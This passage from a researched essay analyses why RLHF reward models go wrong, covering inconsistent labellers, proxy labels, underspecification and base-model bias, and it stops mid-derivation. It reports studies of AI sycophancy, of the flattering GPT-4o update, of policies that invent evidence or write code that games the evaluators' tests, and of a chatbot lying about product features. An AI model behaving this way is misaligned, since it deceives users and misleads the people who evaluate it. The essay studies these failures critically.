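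The match with Southerners without degrees does not show that they labelled the data. The surveys of labellers at OpenAI found mostly graduates. The study did not vary who labelled the data, and a reward model can match a group for other reasons, including values inherited from the language model it was built on. Part of the pattern may also come from how the match was measured. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally produces nearly even percentages, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided. Groups with more extreme political views matched worst, as this explanation predicts. The cause of the recruitment-wave effect in the Community Alignment data is also uncertain, because nobody assigned people to waves at random.

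### Answers without a stable preference

Labellers may also give ratings when they have no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much human feedback has the same problem. They compared ratings that one person had given to the same or nearly the same item, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By that standard, 20% of the repeated ratings in PRISM were inconsistent, as were 36% of those in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are.

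The same person can give very different ratings to identical or reworded text. One participant in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A participant in PluriHarms gave a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm rating of 100, and gave a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out at the time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

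Such answers were not random in PluriHarms, so averaging could not be relied on to remove most of their effect. The less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not have screened these people out in advance.

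Filtering for consistency may select for strict labellers as well as careful ones, because someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however little thought they give each rating. The filtered verdicts are therefore not necessarily the right ones. Removing the other labellers also changes the pool, much like moving from 60/40 to 40/60 in the earlier example.

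It is also uncertain whether results from harm ratings apply to preference data. A labeller who uses the bottom of the scale one day and the top the next may still choose the same response from every pair, and a Bradley–Terry model learns only from the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices are probably stable when one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their results are most worrying for close calls and value-laden questions, where a labeller has to pick one response whatever they think. Developers could measure the problem by showing labellers a small share of pairs twice, some days apart, with the order of the responses reversed.

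### The labeller's changing state

A labeller's judgement may also change with working conditions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) asked whether repetitive labelling changes a labeller's preferences. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that long or distressing work changes what labellers reward, and that many labellers may change in the same direction because they work under similar conditions. They suggest, for instance, that people under strain might come to favour intensely validating, emotional responses.

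The calculation for two groups of labellers also applies to labellers' states. If $p_s$ is the rate at which labellers in state $s$ prefer a response, the reward model learns from the average of $p_s$, weighted by how often each state occurs in the data. Suppose that rested labellers prefer a measured reply to a gushing one 60% of the time and exhausted labellers 45% of the time. If a third of the labels come from exhausted people, the recorded rate is 55%. If nearly all the labels do, the rate approaches 45%, and most labels favour the gushing reply. Recruiting a more representative pool would not help if the new people worked under the same conditions.

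Shared conditions can also make labels less informative than their number suggests. If the errors of any two labellers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ labels on a pair are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.2$, five labels are worth 2.8, forty are worth 4.5, and no number of labels is worth more than five.

The proposal has no supporting data yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present definitions, predictions and a plan for an audit, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who view disturbing material all day, rather than from people who rank chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would look for the predicted style in publicly available models. Finding it would be weak evidence for the proposal, since a model could have learned to gush from well-rested labellers who liked that style.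 A more direct test would give the same people the same pairs early and late in their shifts, in random order, and check whether their choices change in the same direction. Public preference datasets rarely record how long a labeller had been working or what they had read beforehand, so the companies that employ labellers are best placed to run this test.

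## Proxy targets: when the label measures something else

Even careful, rested and representative labellers can supply the wrong label if they answer a different question from the one developers care about. The best-documented example of such a proxy target comes from American health care.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to predict who needs one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used product of this kind at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the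 programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm predicted cost with almost no racial bias. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers to getting care, worse treatment by the health system and less trust in it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' need.

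They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To test whether the label was responsible, they trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

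| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm predicted the other two outcomes fairly well, so the usual accuracy figures did little to reveal the bias. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, and the algorithm that best predicted cost selected the fewest Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost with an index of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

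More data would not have had this effect. Let $Y$ be the recorded label, $T$ the quantity developers want (on the same scale), and $f_n(x)$ the prediction of a model trained on $n$ examples. Its error is

$$f_n(x) - \mathbb{E}[T \mid x] = \big(f_n(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid x]\big).$$

More data and better training shrink the first bracket but not the second, which depends only on the choice of label. Accuracy on held-out examples doesn't measure the second bracket, because those examples are scored against the same label.

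### What a preference record measures

In preference data, $Y$ is somebody's reaction to a response, and developers usually want something further away.

| Recorded | Wanted | How they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller's quick choice | Truth | The labeller has no time to check the facts and picks the answer that sounds right. |
| Upvotes on a public answer | Usefulness | Readers may vote for a clear or entertaining answer without trying it. |
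| A user's thumbs-up | Long-run benefit | The user reacts before acting on the advice, when flattery and good advice can feel much the same. |

Each pair usually agrees, just as sicker patients usually cost more. A small model shows when a quick choice stops tracking truth. Suppose one answer is right and the other wrong. The labeller notices the error with probability $d$ and then picks the right answer. Otherwise the labeller goes by style, and the right answer wins with probability $q$. Overall, the right answer wins at the rate

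$$p = d + (1-d)\,q.$$

With $d = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, the right answer wins 65% of the time, so the labels are noisy but correct more often than not. If the wrong answers are more polished, so that $q = 0.2$, the right answer wins only 44% of the time, and a reward model will learn to score it below the wrong one.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Data from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) give a rough idea of $d$. One group of labellers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors or misstatements of the request did.

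One explanation is that people care little about facts. Another, which the next experiment supports, is that they don't notice the errors. Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions to write in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Labellers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

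| Tone | Factual errors, according to labellers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Of the three styles, the assertive answers contained the most errors, yet labellers reported the fewest in them. The ratios are rough because the 300 outputs were spread over five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), leaving about 60 for each. The researchers also almost certainly noticed the tone of the answers they were checking, which makes the ratios less reliable. But a fall from 57% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance in the sample.

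These labellers also had more reason to check facts than most. Their instructions told them to look for factual errors and to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Labellers who only have to say which answer is better presumably check less.

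Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that confidence may make an answer seem better, or that better answers may seem more confident. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour confidence.

### Agreement with the user

Labellers may also reward a response for agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the labeller's choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

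Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which response labellers preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and labellers also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal. GPT-4 judged which responses were truthful, so an error that both GPT-4 and the labeller missed would have counted as truth.

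They then tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they used the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts as the sycophantic reply, so it was about as persuasive as they could make it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of this preference may be reasonable, because a bare correction gives no reasons. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but it still favored the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

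People showed a similar pattern. Five labellers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them had stated the belief, so vanity can't explain their mistakes. More likely, they couldn't tell which reply was right, which in the small model means that $d$ falls as questions get harder. Sharma and colleagues chose outside judges partly because they expected them to be more reliable than the users.

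Agreeing with the user is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this by having a language model grade both the user's claim and how far each response endorsed it. They report a margin, which is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

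| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data do not show a general taste for flattery, which is surely right for Community Alignment. The Arena figures are less comforting, because the voters wrote the prompts themselves and favoured agreement most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where a good friend would object. Some of these groups may contain little more than a hundred comparisons, in which case the 23.4 could be off by about 14 points in either direction. The study also didn't hold other features constant, so the preferred responses may have won for other reasons. Even if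 agreement wins mostly because users are mostly right, a reward model trained on those accurate labels can still learn a shortcut, which is to favour agreement in general.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

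The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI gives no figures and calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so outsiders cannot tell how much the buttons contributed.

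Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had much the same target as the new reward signal and was unlikely to expose a fault in that target. Checking the hospital algorithm against costs would have failed for the same reason.

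OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target, but it is still a proxy, since people can remain satisfied for years with advice that harms them.

### Learning to convince evaluators

A policy trained on people's judgements of correctness might learn to convince people rather than to be right. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what reward it receives in training. Most research on reward hacking concerns gaps between the training reward and people's judgement. A proxy target creates a gap between people's judgement and correctness, which would remain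 even if the reward model reproduced people's judgements perfectly.

In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once against a reward model made for this task and once against a general one based on Arena votes. In the other task, the policy wrote Python programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by basing the training reward on only the two simplest tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, an average of 34.

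Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
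| Change in wrong outputs accepted (points) | +24.1 | +23.5 | +18.3 |

Correctness barely changed. The trained policies invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

Researchers who later examined the code found two problems with the question-answering task that the paper had not mentioned. The policy received only the opening of each passage, which in almost nine cases out of ten was too little to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they had no way to tell whether an answer was right.

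The critics reproduced the original training result with the general reward model, then gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas it had stayed near 50% (chance) in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed low but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two settings, but they found that the programming set-up had also cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

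The original team replied that they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model, because real labellers with little time can't check a long article either. They added that truncation is common in training software, and that they had neither told the policy to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving.

The reply defends a narrower claim than the paper's. A reward model that never sees the passage corresponds to $d = 0$ in the small model, where style alone determines the result. The experiment shows what a policy may learn in that extreme case, but not that ordinary RLHF produces the same result. The critics' rerun suggests that it doesn't have to. The programming result is stronger evidence, because passing two simple tests is at least some indication of whether a program works. Even there, the missing text may have made the effect look larger.

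### Testing for the wrong target

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the label measured the wrong thing because the hospital had recorded diagnoses as well as costs. Preference datasets rarely contain a second measurement, so developers would have to collect one for a sample of pairs.

For factual questions, researchers could ask experts to check both responses with sources and no time limit, then count how often the labeller chose the more accurate one. The count is most useful broken down by features such as confidence and agreement, since an average can hide a group of pairs on which labellers consistently choose the less accurate response. This only works where experts can establish the answer, which excludes most personal advice.

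Giving labellers more time is cheaper and can distinguish a wrong target from carelessness. Developers would randomly assign each pair of answers to be judged either quickly or with ample time and a search engine. If haste only adds random flips, which pull preference rates towards 50%, confident answers that win 60% of quick choices should win more than 60% of slow ones. If they win only 45% of slow choices, the quick choices depended on something that labellers stop relying on once they can check. About 170 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect a drop of that size.

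Neither test covers consequences that appear only after the conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during an interaction can mislead when the results come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop. A chatbot had access to the features of three products, and the customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. The customer's outcome was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

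When the policy trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the average outcome fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer instead gave ratings after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and outcomes rose together. The design made lying easy, because the customer had no other source of information. But Liang and colleagues also report that, in an online study, real participants had better outcomes and higher satisfaction with the policy trained on the later ratings.

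Developers could run the same comparison on real advice by asking users to rate it immediately and again some weeks after acting on it. Good advice sometimes turns out badly, so they would need to compare averages over many cases. They would also need to follow up with users who don't reply, since these may include the people the advice served worst.

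## Underspecification: what preference data leaves undecided

A reward model can turn out badly even if the developer recruits representative labellers, gives them time to check every fact, and asks them the right question, because many different scoring rules may fit the same correct labels. Something other than the labels determines which of these rules training produces.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

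In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. To detect this, they train the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines, for example, the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. They then compare the trained models on stress tests, whose inputs differ from the training data in ways that matter in practice.

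In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones, so a developer could not have found the copies that handled pixelation better by picking those with the best test scores.

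A wrong label causes a different kind of failure. Retraining the hospital algorithm with a new seed would have reproduced its bias, because the bias came from using cost as the label. Some shortcuts are also unavoidable. If photographs of cows are so blurred that the grass helps identify them, the most accurate classifier has to use the grass. But if every cow is in sharp focus and stands on grass, a classifier that correctly uses shape and one that wrongly uses grass can both score 100%.

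The seed can therefore affect which shortcuts a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times on large amounts of general text, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at this, and their scores correlated with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. They differed much more in how they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so an audit of one model would have been a poor guide to the others.

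### What comparisons leave open

Preference data constrain a model even less than ordinary labels do, because adding a constant $C(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the predicted choices.

By the criterion in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), such an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The constant is therefore harmless for policy training, because it multiplies $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels that factor. It is not harmless when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below 1.

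The size of the score differences matters more. Suppose that two reward models rank three responses in the same order, the starting policy produces each response a third of the time, and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula for the trained policy then gives:

| | Careful answer | Confident bluff | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model's scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy trained on them | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
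| Second reward model's scores | 2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Policy trained on them | 54.4% | 44.6% | 1.0% |

Both reward models get every comparison right, so no accuracy test can distinguish them, and best-of-N sampling would pick the same response with either. But one policy bluffs about an eighth of the time and the other almost half the time. *RewardBench 2* cites a related finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that how well RLHF works depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores for a policy's responses.

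In principle, the choices contain information about the size of a difference, because a higher preference rate implies a larger one. But developers usually have to infer the rates from pairs that were each judged only once. If the model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so no finite scale fits best. The scale then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ does not by itself determine the strength of optimisation.

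### When quality and length rise together

The data can also leave undecided what the score rewards. Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred response is one point better on some scale of quality and also 100 words longer. Let the reward model be

$$r = a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length},$$

with length in hundreds of words. The score difference in every training pair is $a + b$, so the data can determine only that sum. Any positive $a$ and $b$ rank all the pairs correctly. The three models below also give the preferred response the same probability, 95%, so they have the same loss as well as the same accuracy.

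| $a$ (quality) | $b$ (length) | Score difference in training pairs | Score of a short, good answer minus that of a long, poor one | Predicted chance that the short, good answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

The last two columns describe a pair in which one answer is a point better and the other is 100 words longer. Neither the training set nor a test set from the same source contains such a pair. More labels from the same kind of comparison wouldn't help.

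D'Amour and colleagues give an epidemiological example with the same structure. At the start of an epidemic, cases grow at the rate $k - 1/D$, where $k$ measures how quickly an infected person transmits the disease and $D$ is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, which is 0.1 per day both when $k = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $k = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. Yet in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

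In the toy model of training from the section on shortcuts, how strongly the underlying language model represents each feature settles what the data leave undecided. It represented length three times as strongly as quality. Here the two features always favour the same response, so every training step increases length's contribution to the score difference nine times as much as quality's, and no pair corrects the imbalance. When the score difference reaches 3, length contributes 2.7 and quality 0.3. The reward model then scores the short, good answer 2.4 below the long, poor one, even though the labellers chose the better response every time.

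A few pairs of the missing kind would determine both $a$ and $b$. If labellers preferred the short, good answer over the long, bad one 88% of the time, then $a - b = 2$, and together with $a + b = 3$ this gives $a = 2.5$ and $b = 0.5$. Real datasets contain some good short answers, so they probably constrain the measured length bias more tightly than this example suggests. But responses have many other features, and for most of them nobody has checked whether the data contain the comparisons needed to separate their effects.

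### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Several of the same researchers later applied the seed test to reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. At the largest size, the models averaged 71.4% accuracy on preferences between summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points).

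Despite this similar accuracy, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. This disagreement alone isn't alarming, since several of the 16 may have been about equally good. But the winner received higher scores from other reward models that shared a pretraining run with the model that picked it than from those that didn't, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Fine-tuning with a new seed therefore leaves many of a reward model's errors in place, because they come from pretraining.

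An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five models and used the result to choose among summaries. The chosen summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time when the five models came from different pretraining runs and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have had some of the same faults, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles over single models.

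The constant $C(x)$ becomes a practical problem for some ensembles. Suppose one reward model gives two responses scores of 5 and 4, while another gives them 0 and 1. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each response will use the second model's score both times, only because its constant is lower. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

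Averaging reward models can reduce the effect of one model's arbitrary choice, but it doesn't add the information that the labels lack. In the example of quality and length, the average of the first and third models is the second, which scores the good answer and the long one equally. Averaging also fails when all the models share a bias. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of preferred responses and about 8% of rejected ones were in a list format. Yet after policy training against the ensemble, about half of the responses were lists. Three of the five members had the same effect when used alone. These models had the same architecture and learned from the same body of text, so they could all generalise in the same wrong direction. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the labels determined the result.

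Later studies have also found differences between seeds. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on the same language model and trained on the same preferences. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. A score difference of 2 between two responses would mean an 88% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. But this measure may exaggerate the disagreement, because each model could add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing how it ranks the responses. The variance of the score difference between two responses to the same prompt would be a better measure.

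Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't have this problem. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the variability across reward models trained with five different seeds was about 0.011 for overall RewardBench 2 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.072 for one part of the benchmark that depends on subtle differences in preference. As with the image classifiers, the overall score was stable while performance in a particular area depended on the seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that seeds also matter for trained policies: in an experiment on political values, models trained on the same examples with different seeds sometimes gave different answers, although direct preference optimisation generally reduced the variation.

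### Values inherited from the base model

Developers leave the seed to chance, but they choose the base model (the language model from which they build the reward model), mostly for its performance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice also affects the reward model's values.

Their method, exhaustive token search, works because a reward model can score any text, including a single word. They give the model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in its vocabulary as the complete response. Sorting the scores shows the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling responses from a policy. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest,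 even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and ten leading reward models. To save computation, they scored only words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled. One dictionary covers agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "family" or "friendship"). For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with the words.

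The two families differ only in degree, and Christian and colleagues call the effect medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary the families share, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were also more common than agency words in their top ten.

The difference exists before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma language models gave to the same words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained ones. They also compared instruction-following models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was relatively more typical of Llama and "Love" of Gemma, and the gap generally grew with model size.

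They then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data made the gap smaller, but mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs or more.

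Even that amount was not enough for every base model. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between publicly available Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved its values too.

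Underspecification is a natural explanation for these results. Presumably few labellers had to choose between a response that praises freedom and an otherwise equal one that praises love. Where the pairs don't settle a question, the reward model keeps much of its initial bias. A larger dataset is more likely to contain pairs that bear on the question, which would explain why the gap shrinks, but slowly, as data is added. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, since policies usually write paragraphs, and the controlled runs used models of only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

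Reward models also inherit a slight preference for their base model's writing. *RewardBench 2* measured this by having reward models rank responses from eight language models to each of 977 prompts. They tended to rank their own base model's responses higher than other reward models did. Differences in quality can't explain this, since all the reward models ranked the same responses.

A larger effect appeared when reward models were used to train a policy. The table compares two reward models trained on the same preference data with the same learning rate and number of passes. They started from different base models, Llama Instruct and Tulu, which are both refinements of the same pretrained Llama model. The policy started from the same version of Tulu that served as a base model, and it averaged 54.1 on the test tasks before training.

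| Base of the reward model | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-N result | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The reward model built on Llama Instruct was better at scoring finished responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. Two other reward models with the same base did only slightly better, at 55.8 and 56.4. *RewardBench 2* attributes the weak training results to the mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy. The size of the score differences may also contribute, since it affects policy training but not best-of-N, but the experiment did not test this.

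The choice of base model also affects a reward model's accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%. They also report that half of the benchmark's top 30 entries in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. Agreement among leading reward models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right, because many of them may have inherited the same leanings from their base models.

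### What labellers can be blamed for

If two reward models are trained on the same labellers' choices, and one favours freedom while the other favours love, the labellers can't have caused the difference. They may have caused what the two models have in common, but the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment show that models can share a tendency the labels don't support.

Underspecification also limits what a new labeller pool can achieve. Changing the pool can reverse a score when the pairs test the feature and people disagree about it. If hardly any pairs test the feature, having new labellers judge the same pairs won't settle it. A developer who finds an unwanted bias could therefore start by counting the training pairs in which the feature varies and other features don't vary with it. The developer could then retrain on the same data with a different base model. If the bias disappears,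 the labels did not require it. If it remains, the cause could still be something both base models learned in pretraining, and the developer would need to show labellers new pairs that isolate the feature.

Good behaviour from a reward model doesn't show that its labels were informative either. In the example of quality and length, a base model that represented quality more strongly than length would have produced a good reward model from the same uninformative pairs. The developer might reasonably credit the labellers, keep the dataset, and switch to a newer base model the following year. The new reward model could then favour long, poor answers, even with the same labels.

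## How policy training enlarges a small bias

Policy training, which has no counterpart in classifiers, makes high-scoring responses more probable. A feature that raises the score even slightly can therefore become common in the policy's responses.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition under which policy training enlarges a bias. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but their main result holds for any feature of a response. They use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, while the argument below uses β for the coefficient itself, as in the earlier sections.

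### The covariance rule

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. By the formula for the ideal trained policy, the feature's share after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is an average over the starting policy's responses and $Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting its share before training gives

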